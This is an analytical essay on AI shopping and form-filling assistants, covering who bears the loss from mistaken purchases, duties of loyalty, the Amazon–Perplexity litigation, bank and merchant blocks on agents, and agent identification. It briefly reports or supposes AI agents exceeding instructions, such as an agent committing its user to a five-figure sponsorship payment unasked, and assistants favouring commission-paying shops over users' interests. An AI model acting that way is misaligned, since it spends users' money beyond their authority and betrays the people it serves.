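Some mistakes may still be nobody's fault. The provider might have tested the assistant thoroughly and published its error rate, the user might have been clear, and the shop's page might have been accurate. Matthias describes a similar ordinary accident, in which a technician loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Society blames nobody and shares the cost, for example through taxes or insurance.

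His argument seems more troubling than this because he mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. If they are separate, a blameless mistake with a filter leaves only a financial loss, and it could be fair to ask the company that profits from the assistant to cover it as a cost of doing business.

### The user who taps "approve"

Another danger is that the nearest human takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, while the technology keeps its good reputation. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

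Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so pilots who were used to monitoring the plane suddenly had to fly it, and they stalled it. American news reports focused on their errors, although Airbus had already recognised the problem with the sensors and begun replacing them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators turned off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. The press blamed human error, but the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level.

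Elish does not think every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered none. The technicians could not have known, and the press blamed the computer.

A user who approves a purchase is in a better position than the pilots, because there is usually no emergency and refusing has few consequences. If the screen clearly lists 72 eggs and the user approves them, the user deserves a fair share of the blame. But if the screen for a gym membership shows "$10 today" and omits the twelve-month minimum term, the user is more like the operators at Three Mile Island, who also weren't shown the most important fact. A user worn down by dozens of prompts that day also has less control than one would assume from the record of approvals.

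Whether the user is in the crumple zone therefore depends largely on what the screen showed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly places people who review AI agents' actions in the crumple zone unless the record shows what they could see. So a provider should keep a copy of the approval screen as well as proof of the fingerprint.

*Acting with AI* (2026) applies much the same test to a case in which a user asks an agent to arrange meetings and speaking opportunities, and the agent negotiates by itself and agrees to a five-figure sponsorship payment. The paper considers it critical whether the interface gave the user "a meaningful chance to verify" the commitment beforehand. It argues that a general request for meetings should not authorise such a payment, but that a user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to pay might bear part of the loss.

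Elish adds that people who believe they are at fault might not use their legal rights. Someone who finds their own approval in an app's history may never ask for a refund, even if the shop misled them. Complaint figures could therefore understate the problems with approved purchases.

### Four ways to assign the loss

Finding out who deserves blame for a wrong filter can easily cost more than the filter. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi's approach to accidents instead aims to minimise the total cost of accidents, of preventing them and of administering the rules (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998). This usually means placing the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) develops this into a test of which party was best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the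 cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison.

Suppose an assistant orders the wrong filter once in every 100 orders, and each mistake costs $30. The average loss is then 30 cents per order.

- The provider can compare product numbers automatically for 2 cents per order. This catches 90% of the mistakes and saves 27 cents.
- The user can check each order, which takes 5 cents' worth of time. This catches 60% of the mistakes and saves 18 cents.

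The provider can prevent more of the loss than the user can, and for less money. If the provider has to pay for mistakes, it has a good reason to install a check, which costs 2 cents per order. Only 3 cents of loss per order would then remain, too little to be worth the user's time to check as well. If the user has to pay instead, the provider saves the 2 cents by leaving the check out, unless customers notice and go elsewhere.

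The table applies four rules to three mistakes. In the ambiguous case, a user with two heaters asks for "a heater filter" and gets one for the wrong heater. In the misread case, the user gives the product number and the assistant orders something else. In the misleading case, the shop wrongly states that the filter fits.

| Who bears the loss | Ambiguous instruction | Clear instruction misread | Misleading page |
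|---|---|---|---|
| User | Users write more clearly, but the provider has little reason to make the assistant ask | The user pays for an error they could catch only by checking | The user pays and the shop keeps the money |
| Provider | The assistant asks more questions, but users can afford to be vague | The company that can fix the fault pays | The provider improves its checks, but the shop still profits unless it has to repay the provider |
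| Merchant, through returns | The shop pays for a misunderstanding it could not see | The shop pays for a fault in software it does not control | The company that wrote the page pays |
| Cheapest preventer | The user or provider, depending on what the assistant could have found out | Usually the provider | Usually the merchant |

The ambiguous instruction is hard to settle even under Calabresi's approach. The provider could easily have prevented the mistake if the user's past orders showed which filter they needed, or if the assistant could have asked "Which heater?" But if the assistant had no information indicating a second heater, the user could have prevented the mistake by adding one word to the instruction.

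*Delegation Rights* also favours placing responsibility on whoever is best placed to prevent or control a risk. It would make providers responsible for actions outside the user's instructions and for failing to keep required logs. Account holders would answer for misconduct such as giving fraudulent instructions or knowingly overriding required warnings. An honest user who gave vague instructions has done neither. Splitting the resulting losses equally between user and provider would at least give both some reason to be careful.

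When an assistant misreads a clear instruction, there is a good case for making the provider pay without proof of fault. A user cannot inspect the model or its training, so proving that the provider was careless would be very hard. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* describes a proposal by the scholar Lior that reaches a similar result by comparing AI agents with employees, whose employers often have to answer for their conduct.

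If a misleading page caused the mistake, it can be hard to prove what the assistant saw. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests how ready merchants are for AI agents, notes that the agent's record is the only record of the terms displayed when it decided. The shop may have corrected the page by the time anyone complains. Unless the assistant's provider keeps copies of pages, it may be unable to show that the shop should pay, and might have to bear the loss itself.

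Returns seem unfair to the merchant when its page was accurate, but they are cheap to administer because nobody has to establish who made the mistake. If an investigation would cost $50, it may be better for a shop to take back a filter bought by mistake and lose $8 on handling. Returns work less well for a missed pottery class, because the studio cannot resell the place once the class is over. Shops may also raise their prices to cover these costs, even for customers who never use an assistant.

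*AI Agents and the Law* suggests that a chargeback can often undo an assistant's mistaken purchase. This is less likely to work if card rules treat the purchase as authorised. It would also be harsh on a shop that delivered exactly what the assistant ordered, since the shop could lose both the sale price and the handling costs.

### Settling the loss in advance

Working out who could have prevented the mistake most cheaply in every dispute would use up much of the saving, so it makes sense to decide in advance for whole categories of mistake. The card industry did this for some counterfeit fraud. Its rule, which Wagman cites as a precedent, put the loss on whichever party had not adopted chip technology. For example, if a criminal used a copy of a chip card at a shop that could read only magnetic stripes, the shop could bear the loss instead of the card issuer. This gave shops a strong reason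 to buy new terminals.

A similar rule could make a provider pay if it cannot produce the user's instruction, or a shop pay if it agreed to check orders against signed instructions and skipped the check. But it is much harder to establish whether an assistant misunderstood someone than whether a terminal reads chips. The precedent therefore supports penalties for missing records and skipped checks better than penalties for poor judgement.

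Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, made three proposals in November 2026:

- Instructions should record the user's intent, including priorities, acceptable trade-offs and conditions for asking, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me".
- Rules should settle in advance who bears a loss when an assistant stays within its spending limit but departs from those instructions. One option is the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply.
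- Assistants should have a duty of loyalty to their users, with enforceable standards on conflicts of interest.

Recording the user's conditions should help, because assistants are much better at following stated limits than guessing unstated ones. In Wagman's example, the refund condition would have stopped the assistant from buying flights for the wrong weekend, or at least made it ask first. A priority such as "somewhere relaxing" is harder to apply, since reasonable people could disagree about whether a hotel satisfies it.

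On 14 April 2026, American Express announced that it would protect customers from mistaken purchases by registered AI agents (Fortune, 2026). American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the planned terms, which apply to US credit cards. A purchase qualifies only if the agent sent American Express the purchase intent that the customer authenticated and the purchase deviated from it. The customer must first try to return the item where possible. American Express may reject claims that depend on subjective words such as "best".

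These terms would probably cover the misread instruction if the authenticated intent contained the right product number, but probably not the ambiguous one, because a filter for either heater would match "a heater filter". They might also not cover a user who approved an intent after the assistant had copied the wrong number into it. American Express can change the terms at any time, but the plan shows that a company can offer to pay for some of these mistakes without waiting for a court to assign blame.

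The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes broader model rules for digital assistants in consumer contracts. Under Article 22, an assistant's actions may not count as the consumer's if they depart from reasonable expectations. This could free the user from an unexpected order, but the merchant might then lose the sale. The institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* says the rules also cover suppliers' liability to third parties, so some of the loss could pass to the supplier.

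The model rules have no legal force. The European Law Institute and UNCITRAL have also been working on contract terms that companies could adopt without new legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* gives the project's end date as November 2026. Wagman doubts that industry will solve the problem alone, because every company writing the standards would prefer that someone else bear the loss. The banks' new terms, which make customers bear it, support that view.

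### Higher prices, careless users and false claims

Making providers compensate users could raise subscription prices. Using the invented figures above, and assuming no product-number check, compensation would cost 30 cents per order. Someone who places ten orders a month would add $3 to the provider's costs, a noticeable amount on a $20 subscription. But users already bear these losses, and the unlucky ones bear most of them. Liability would spread the losses among all subscribers and add the expense of handling claims. It would also reward providers that reduce their error rates.

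The effect could be much larger for official forms. A provider that had to pay $20,000 for one false answer to an insurer might refuse to submit insurance forms. It might instead require users to answer the important questions themselves, which would be a good result.

At the institute's event, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University said that some of the liability provisions might burden suppliers too much and discourage innovation. She also worried about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned against overly rigid obligations. These concerns are more persuasive for mistakes caused by ambiguous instructions, which providers cannot always prevent, than for mistakes in product numbers, which a simple program could check.

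Compensation might also make users careless, since someone who expects a refund has less reason to mention the second heater. Insurers handle this by leaving part of each loss with the customer. If users bore the first $10, they would still lose that much on a $30 mistake, and they would also have to wait for the right filter.

False claims are harder to deal with. The provider normally has a record of the conversation, so it can detect them more easily than a bank can. However, it would also save money by interpreting that record in its own favour. An independent reviewer could settle larger disputes, and the user could win automatically if the provider had not kept a record of the instruction.

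### Whether EU product liability covers lost money

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). The directive treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers (European Union, *Liability for defective products*, 2024).

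The directive does not cover a purely financial loss, because Article 6 limits compensation to death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. Under the preamble, "pure economic loss" should not by itself trigger liability. Paying a shop $60 is not damage to property, even if money counts as property, because the money is not damaged or destroyed. A claim could also fail under Article 7, which defines a defect as a lack of safety, because an assistant that buys the wrong filter may be safe.

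Financial losses can count if they result from a listed kind of damage. If a defective assistant destroyed a user's family photographs while filling in a form, the cost of restoring them could qualify. The directive also leaves users free to bring claims under national contract or negligence law.

Although it would not help the filter buyer, the directive contains several rules that a law on mistaken transactions could borrow. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. This would help when the provider holds the only record of the conversation. Compensation can be reduced if the injured person was also at fault, which partly addresses the worry about careless users. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce it. Under a similar rule for purchases, a user could claim the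 whole loss from the provider if a shop's misleading page and a faulty assistant together caused the mistake. Companies also cannot use their contracts to escape liability to the injured person.

### A duty of loyalty

Rules about mistakes do not help when an assistant makes a choice that benefits its provider. If a user has approved two shops, the assistant could buy the right filter for $5 more at the shop that pays its provider a commission, and the user may never notice. Over a million such orders, users would lose $5 million.

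Wagman would extend to assistants something like the loyalty that human agents owe. The proposal is based on financial regulation, which requires brokers and advisers to disclose conflicts and act in the client's best interest. The European Law Institute's model rules also address suppliers' conflicts of interest, and would require suppliers to warn users about trading partners they know to be problematic.

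Disclosure alone might achieve little. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, "Sponsored" labels made no statistically significant difference to which books people chose. An obligation to act in the user's interest would be stronger, but a single order would rarely prove a breach, because the more expensive shop might deliver sooner or have better reviews. An auditor with access to the provider's records could compare thousands of orders and test whether commissions affected the choice of shop after accounting for price, delivery and quality.

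A strict duty could also threaten free assistants that depend on commissions, as Meta intends Muse to do. But such a duty could still allow a provider to accept a commission from a shop that the assistant would have chosen anyway.

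## Whether websites and banks may turn assistants away

A user's permission lets an assistant act for them, but it doesn't oblige anyone else to deal with the assistant. An assistant with full permission to book a pottery class can still fail because the studio doesn't want bookings from software. In autumn 2026, some large shops, airlines and banks began refusing to deal with assistants.

### What each side stands to lose

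Fraud is the worry merchants voice most openly. At the panel Kahn reported on, Norman Menz, who runs the cybersecurity company Flare, said criminals could hijack people's legitimate assistants or run their own with stolen cards and identities. Ben Leventhal, whose company runs a restaurant rewards scheme, expected merchants to bear that risk for now, as they do in most online card sales.

Returns are another cost. Matt Maher gave the panel the example of an assistant that buys a blazer from the Gap by mistake. The Gap did nothing wrong, but a loyal customer will probably complain to the store and expect a refund, whatever the store's terms say.

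Shops also earn money from the sponsored products they show customers. The models that Allouah and colleagues tested were less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" label, so sellers might pay less for sponsorship if assistants did most of the shopping. Assistants can also raise a company's costs without bringing it a sale. If an assistant asks forty insurers for a quote, and each quote costs the insurer 50 cents in data checks, the insurers together spend $20 to sell one policy.

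The user loses choice if a shop refuses the assistant, and may lose access altogether if they cannot easily use the shop's page themselves.

Fraud and wasted quotes are costs that somebody has to pay. Lost advertising income is a weaker reason to turn assistants away, because customers have never had a duty to look at advertisements, though a shop that loses the income may raise its prices.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

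The main court case concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity that includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step, and the user's own browser carries them out. On the facts before the court, Amazon's servers therefore exchanged data only with the user's browser, not directly with Perplexity.

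Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity went ahead anyway. It also declined to give the assistant a distinctive user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Amazon could have used that string to recognise and block the assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of hiding when Comet was shopping for a real person and of refusing to stop when asked.

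Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts. Perplexity's legal defence was that an assistant sent to Amazon acts no differently from a person visiting the site in a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). The general argument is that customers may use the store with whatever software they choose, so the software has the same rights as the customer.

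One reply is that Amazon gives customers access on conditions, and they can't give an assistant more access than they have. Similarly, a gym member may use the gym but may not lend a friend the membership card. But if a shop's conditions could ban any software it disliked, they could also ban screen readers, which operate the page for their users too. The customer's right to delegate and the shop's right to set conditions both need some limit, and the courts have so far avoided setting one.

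On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws, because it sent private user data to its own servers and kept entering Amazon's systems after Amazon told it to stop. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision against a company whose service caused messages to be sent on Facebook's site.

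The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it within about a week (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)). Groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla then filed briefs supporting Perplexity (EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026)). The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute also did so, out of concern for journalists and researchers who collect data from websites (ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026)).

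On 4 August the appeals court overturned the order. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" as a person. It held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the user who accessed Amazon (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for shopping with an assistant. They wrote that banning Comet "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

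Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, and on 10 September it lost again, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### What the ruling leaves open

The Ninth Circuit decided that Perplexity was probably not hacking. It did not decide that Amazon has to serve assistants, and it added, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

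Much depends on where the browser runs. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might reach a different result if the provider's own servers contacted the merchant, as they do when an assistant runs its browser in a data centre. This distinction is strange, because the shop sees the same order and the user gets the same goods either way. It follows from the wording of a hacking statute and is of little help in deciding when a shop ought to be able to refuse.

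The ruling may also have moved some of the legal risk onto users. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon could try to hold the user responsible. In comments added to McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman points to a footnote in which the court says Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In his view, strict terms could leave people legally exposed for everyday browsing, but Amazon made its wishes very clear, and server operators need some power to keep out hostile traffic.

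A company that defeats a hacking claim can still lose for breach of contract. hiQ, which collected public profiles from LinkedIn, won in the Ninth Circuit in 2022, but the trial court then found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages against hiQ and a permanent ban.

Amazon appears to be trying something similar. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can show that those servers did contact the store directly, the main ground of the August ruling would no longer apply. The case is back in the trial court, which appears not to have ruled on the new complaint by early December 2026.

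### Which businesses refuse assistants

A shop doesn't need a court order to block software it can detect. Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse the day before it filed the new complaint, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Users saw a pop-up saying that an unauthorised AI agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency.

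Amazon's specific complaints vary in strength. It says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. That would address the risk of the model leaking a password, but not the risk of someone breaking into Meta's storage. Amazon also objects that assistants bypass its personalised pages and show people products without considering their shopping history. This objection seems to serve Amazon more than its customers, who could open the personalised page if they wanted it.

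An Amazon spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared Muse to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a delivery app advertises a restaurant's menu to the public, while Muse runs an errand for one customer. A customer doesn't need a restaurant's consent to send a friend to collect dinner.

Amazon's own tool, Buy for Me, which orders from other companies' websites for Amazon customers, is more like the delivery app, and Amazon seems to have cared less about consent when it was the one sending the software. Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon, found that Amazon had copied her listings and was placing orders from anonymous email addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026). She didn't mind until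 customers started complaining. Amazon says the range grew from 65,000 products to over half a million. In March 2026 it added a way for merchants to submit their products themselves, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*.

Companies may also turn away assistants other than Muse. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's assistants too. According to Steele, United Airlines announced in November that it would restrict assistants on its website and app, including those that arrive through travel agencies and price-comparison sites.

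Many merchants admit assistants, though usually through a channel they have agreed to, as Etsy sellers did with Instant Checkout. OpenAI published a guide for businesses alongside ChatGPT Wallet, partly to persuade them to admit assistants. Melissa Bridgeford of Wizard Commerce thought in June that the industry was becoming more willing to do so. But she has a commercial interest because she sells shopping assistants, and the largest refusals came later.

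Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, asks how money will change hands between these companies, which may well determine which assistants are allowed in. A shop that now refuses every assistant could later admit one in return for a share of the commission. Users would then nominally have a choice of assistants, but only those whose companies had paid could use the shop.

A refusal matters more when the user has fewer alternatives. If one shop turns away an assistant, the user can buy elsewhere or place the order by hand, but a city benefits office has no competitors. The case for requiring public services and monopolies to accept assistants is therefore much stronger than the case for requiring shops to do so, especially where a disabled user depends on the assistant to complete the form.

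### JPMorgan's two blocks

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, restricts outside AI agents' access to customers' accounts. On 13 October 2026 its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let in just any outside agent, because of the danger to both customers and the bank. *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026) describes the policy. Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Citi also restrict outside tools, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026).

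There is little evidence that assistants have misbehaved inside customers' accounts. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Axios reported some appeared to have exceeded their instructions, but that Reuters could not immediately verify this. A bank may still be right to act before it has figures on losses, because an assistant with the customer's password can usually do whatever the customer can.

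The second block concerns shopping. On 13 November, the day ChatGPT Wallet came out, The Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan was stopping assistants from paying with credit card numbers its customers had given them. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) adds that assistants were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citi. An assistant might therefore be able to pay with one of a user's cards but not another.

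JPMorgan has a sound reason to object to customers sharing card numbers with assistants, because card numbers lack the limits built into a payment token. As reported, the block covers assistants that hold the card number, so it could move customers towards tokens, which are safer. The block would be harder to defend if JPMorgan also refused tokens from assistants it had no commercial agreement with.

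Stripe gets assistants' purchases through by paying the merchant with a single-use virtual card, so the merchant never receives the customer's own card number. But merchants complain that this counts as a commercial card, which costs them more to accept. For example, if the fee were 2% on consumer cards and 3% on commercial ones (invented rates), a merchant would pay $1.80 on a $60 filter instead of $1.20. A grocer with a 2% profit margin would lose half its profit on each of these sales.

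The complaint shows how a safety measure can shift its cost to someone who had no say in it. A merchant with thin margins might respond by blocking assistants or charging everyone slightly more. Users may also dislike having the payment method chosen for them. PYMNTS found that 52% of consumers want to choose how they pay when an assistant arranges a $300 purchase.

### When submitting costs nothing

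Most of the harms considered so far affect the user or someone dealing with the user. When forms take little effort to submit, the submissions can also harm other people trying to use the same service, even if every assistant does exactly what its user asked.

Job applications are the clearest case. Suppose 100 people apply for a job, and the employer spends three minutes on each application, or five hours in all. If assistants make applying effortless and 1,000 people apply, the employer needs 50 hours. There is still only one job, so each applicant's chance falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Everyone may have acted sensibly, since an extra application takes them no effort.

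The New York Times reported in June 2025 that LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 job applications a minute, over 45% more than a year earlier. That figure doesn't separate applications that assistants submitted from those that people wrote with AI or sent with one click, and a weak job market would also raise it.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com to study how language models affect who gets hired. Before language models spread, employers were willing to pay more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, presumably because the effort was evidence about the worker, but afterwards they were not. In the study's economic model, if employers can no longer learn anything about ability from written applications, they hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These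 results are simulated and concern writing applications more than submitting them, but an assistant that also submits them would remove the little effort that remains.

Ticket sales show why fake accounts matter. In August 2025 the FTC sued a ticket broker, Key Investment Group, alleging that it had used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six per buyer. The alleged purchases took place in 2023 and did not require a modern assistant. An assistant that can open accounts and receive confirmation emails would let people without a broker's equipment do the same.

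Public consultations were vulnerable even earlier. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission about internet regulation in 2017 were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them with simple software, using made-up names that investigators could identify as fake. An assistant could write a different comment for each of a million real people who had agreed with a tap, and it would be much less clear that anyone had done anything wrong.

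Banning assistants is a poor remedy for these problems, because people who want to flood a form are the least likely to obey. Limiting the number of submissions per person works better than a ban, provided the recipient can check identities, but those checks require everyone who fills in the form to hand over more personal data. Concert organisers can sell tickets by lottery, so that speed gives no advantage, and an agency can judge comments by their arguments instead of counting them. Employers could charge a refundable deposit, but that would deter poor applicants more than careless ones.

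### Whether assistants should identify themselves

Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if the recipient knew that software had submitted the form. A shop could use fraud checks designed for assistants, ask the human customer to confirm a subscription, and compare how often assistants' orders and other orders are returned. An insurer could ask whether the applicant had seen the answers. Without identification, merchants must guess which customers are software, and they will sometimes turn away a real person.

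A website can't reliably identify an assistant by its user-agent string, because any program can send any text in that field. The signatures in Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol are much harder to fake.

Websites can shut out software that identifies itself, which helps explain Perplexity's refusal to label Comet. In August 2025, Amazon added six more AI crawlers, from companies including Meta and Google, to its list of programs that are told to stay away, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). That November it added the program that ChatGPT uses to look up live pages when someone asks a question, Modern Retail (2025) reports. The list, kept in a file called robots.txt, stops only programs that identify themselves and comply with it, so an assistant that presents itself as an ordinary browser still gets in.

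Amazon reportedly plans to block Google's and OpenAI's assistants too, so a claim that it would treat a well-behaved, labelled assistant differently would be hard to rely on.

Identification could also cost the user money. Buecheler and colleagues found that the same sales claim can sway one model far more than another. A shop that knew which model was visiting could show it a page that human customers would never see, with the claim that works best on that model or a higher price if the model tends to accept the first offer.

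Requiring assistants to identify themselves would therefore be fairer if it came with limits on how recipients may use the information. An assistant could disclose that it is software acting for a customer, and prove that a known provider is responsible for it, without revealing which model it uses or the user's spending limit. A shop could refuse the assistant because of its conduct, such as fraud or excessive requests, and charge for any real extra cost, but could not raise the price of the goods. Regulators could check for higher prices by visiting the same shop with assistants that identify themselves and assistants that don't.

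Shops would object that this rule limits their freedom to choose their customers, and small ones might struggle to justify each refusal. The rule could start with very large platforms and essential services, where users have the fewest alternatives. The duty for assistants to identify themselves should probably apply first to official forms and job applications, whether or not it is extended to shopping, because the recipients rely on knowing who supplied the answers and have much less to gain than shops do from charging an assistant more.
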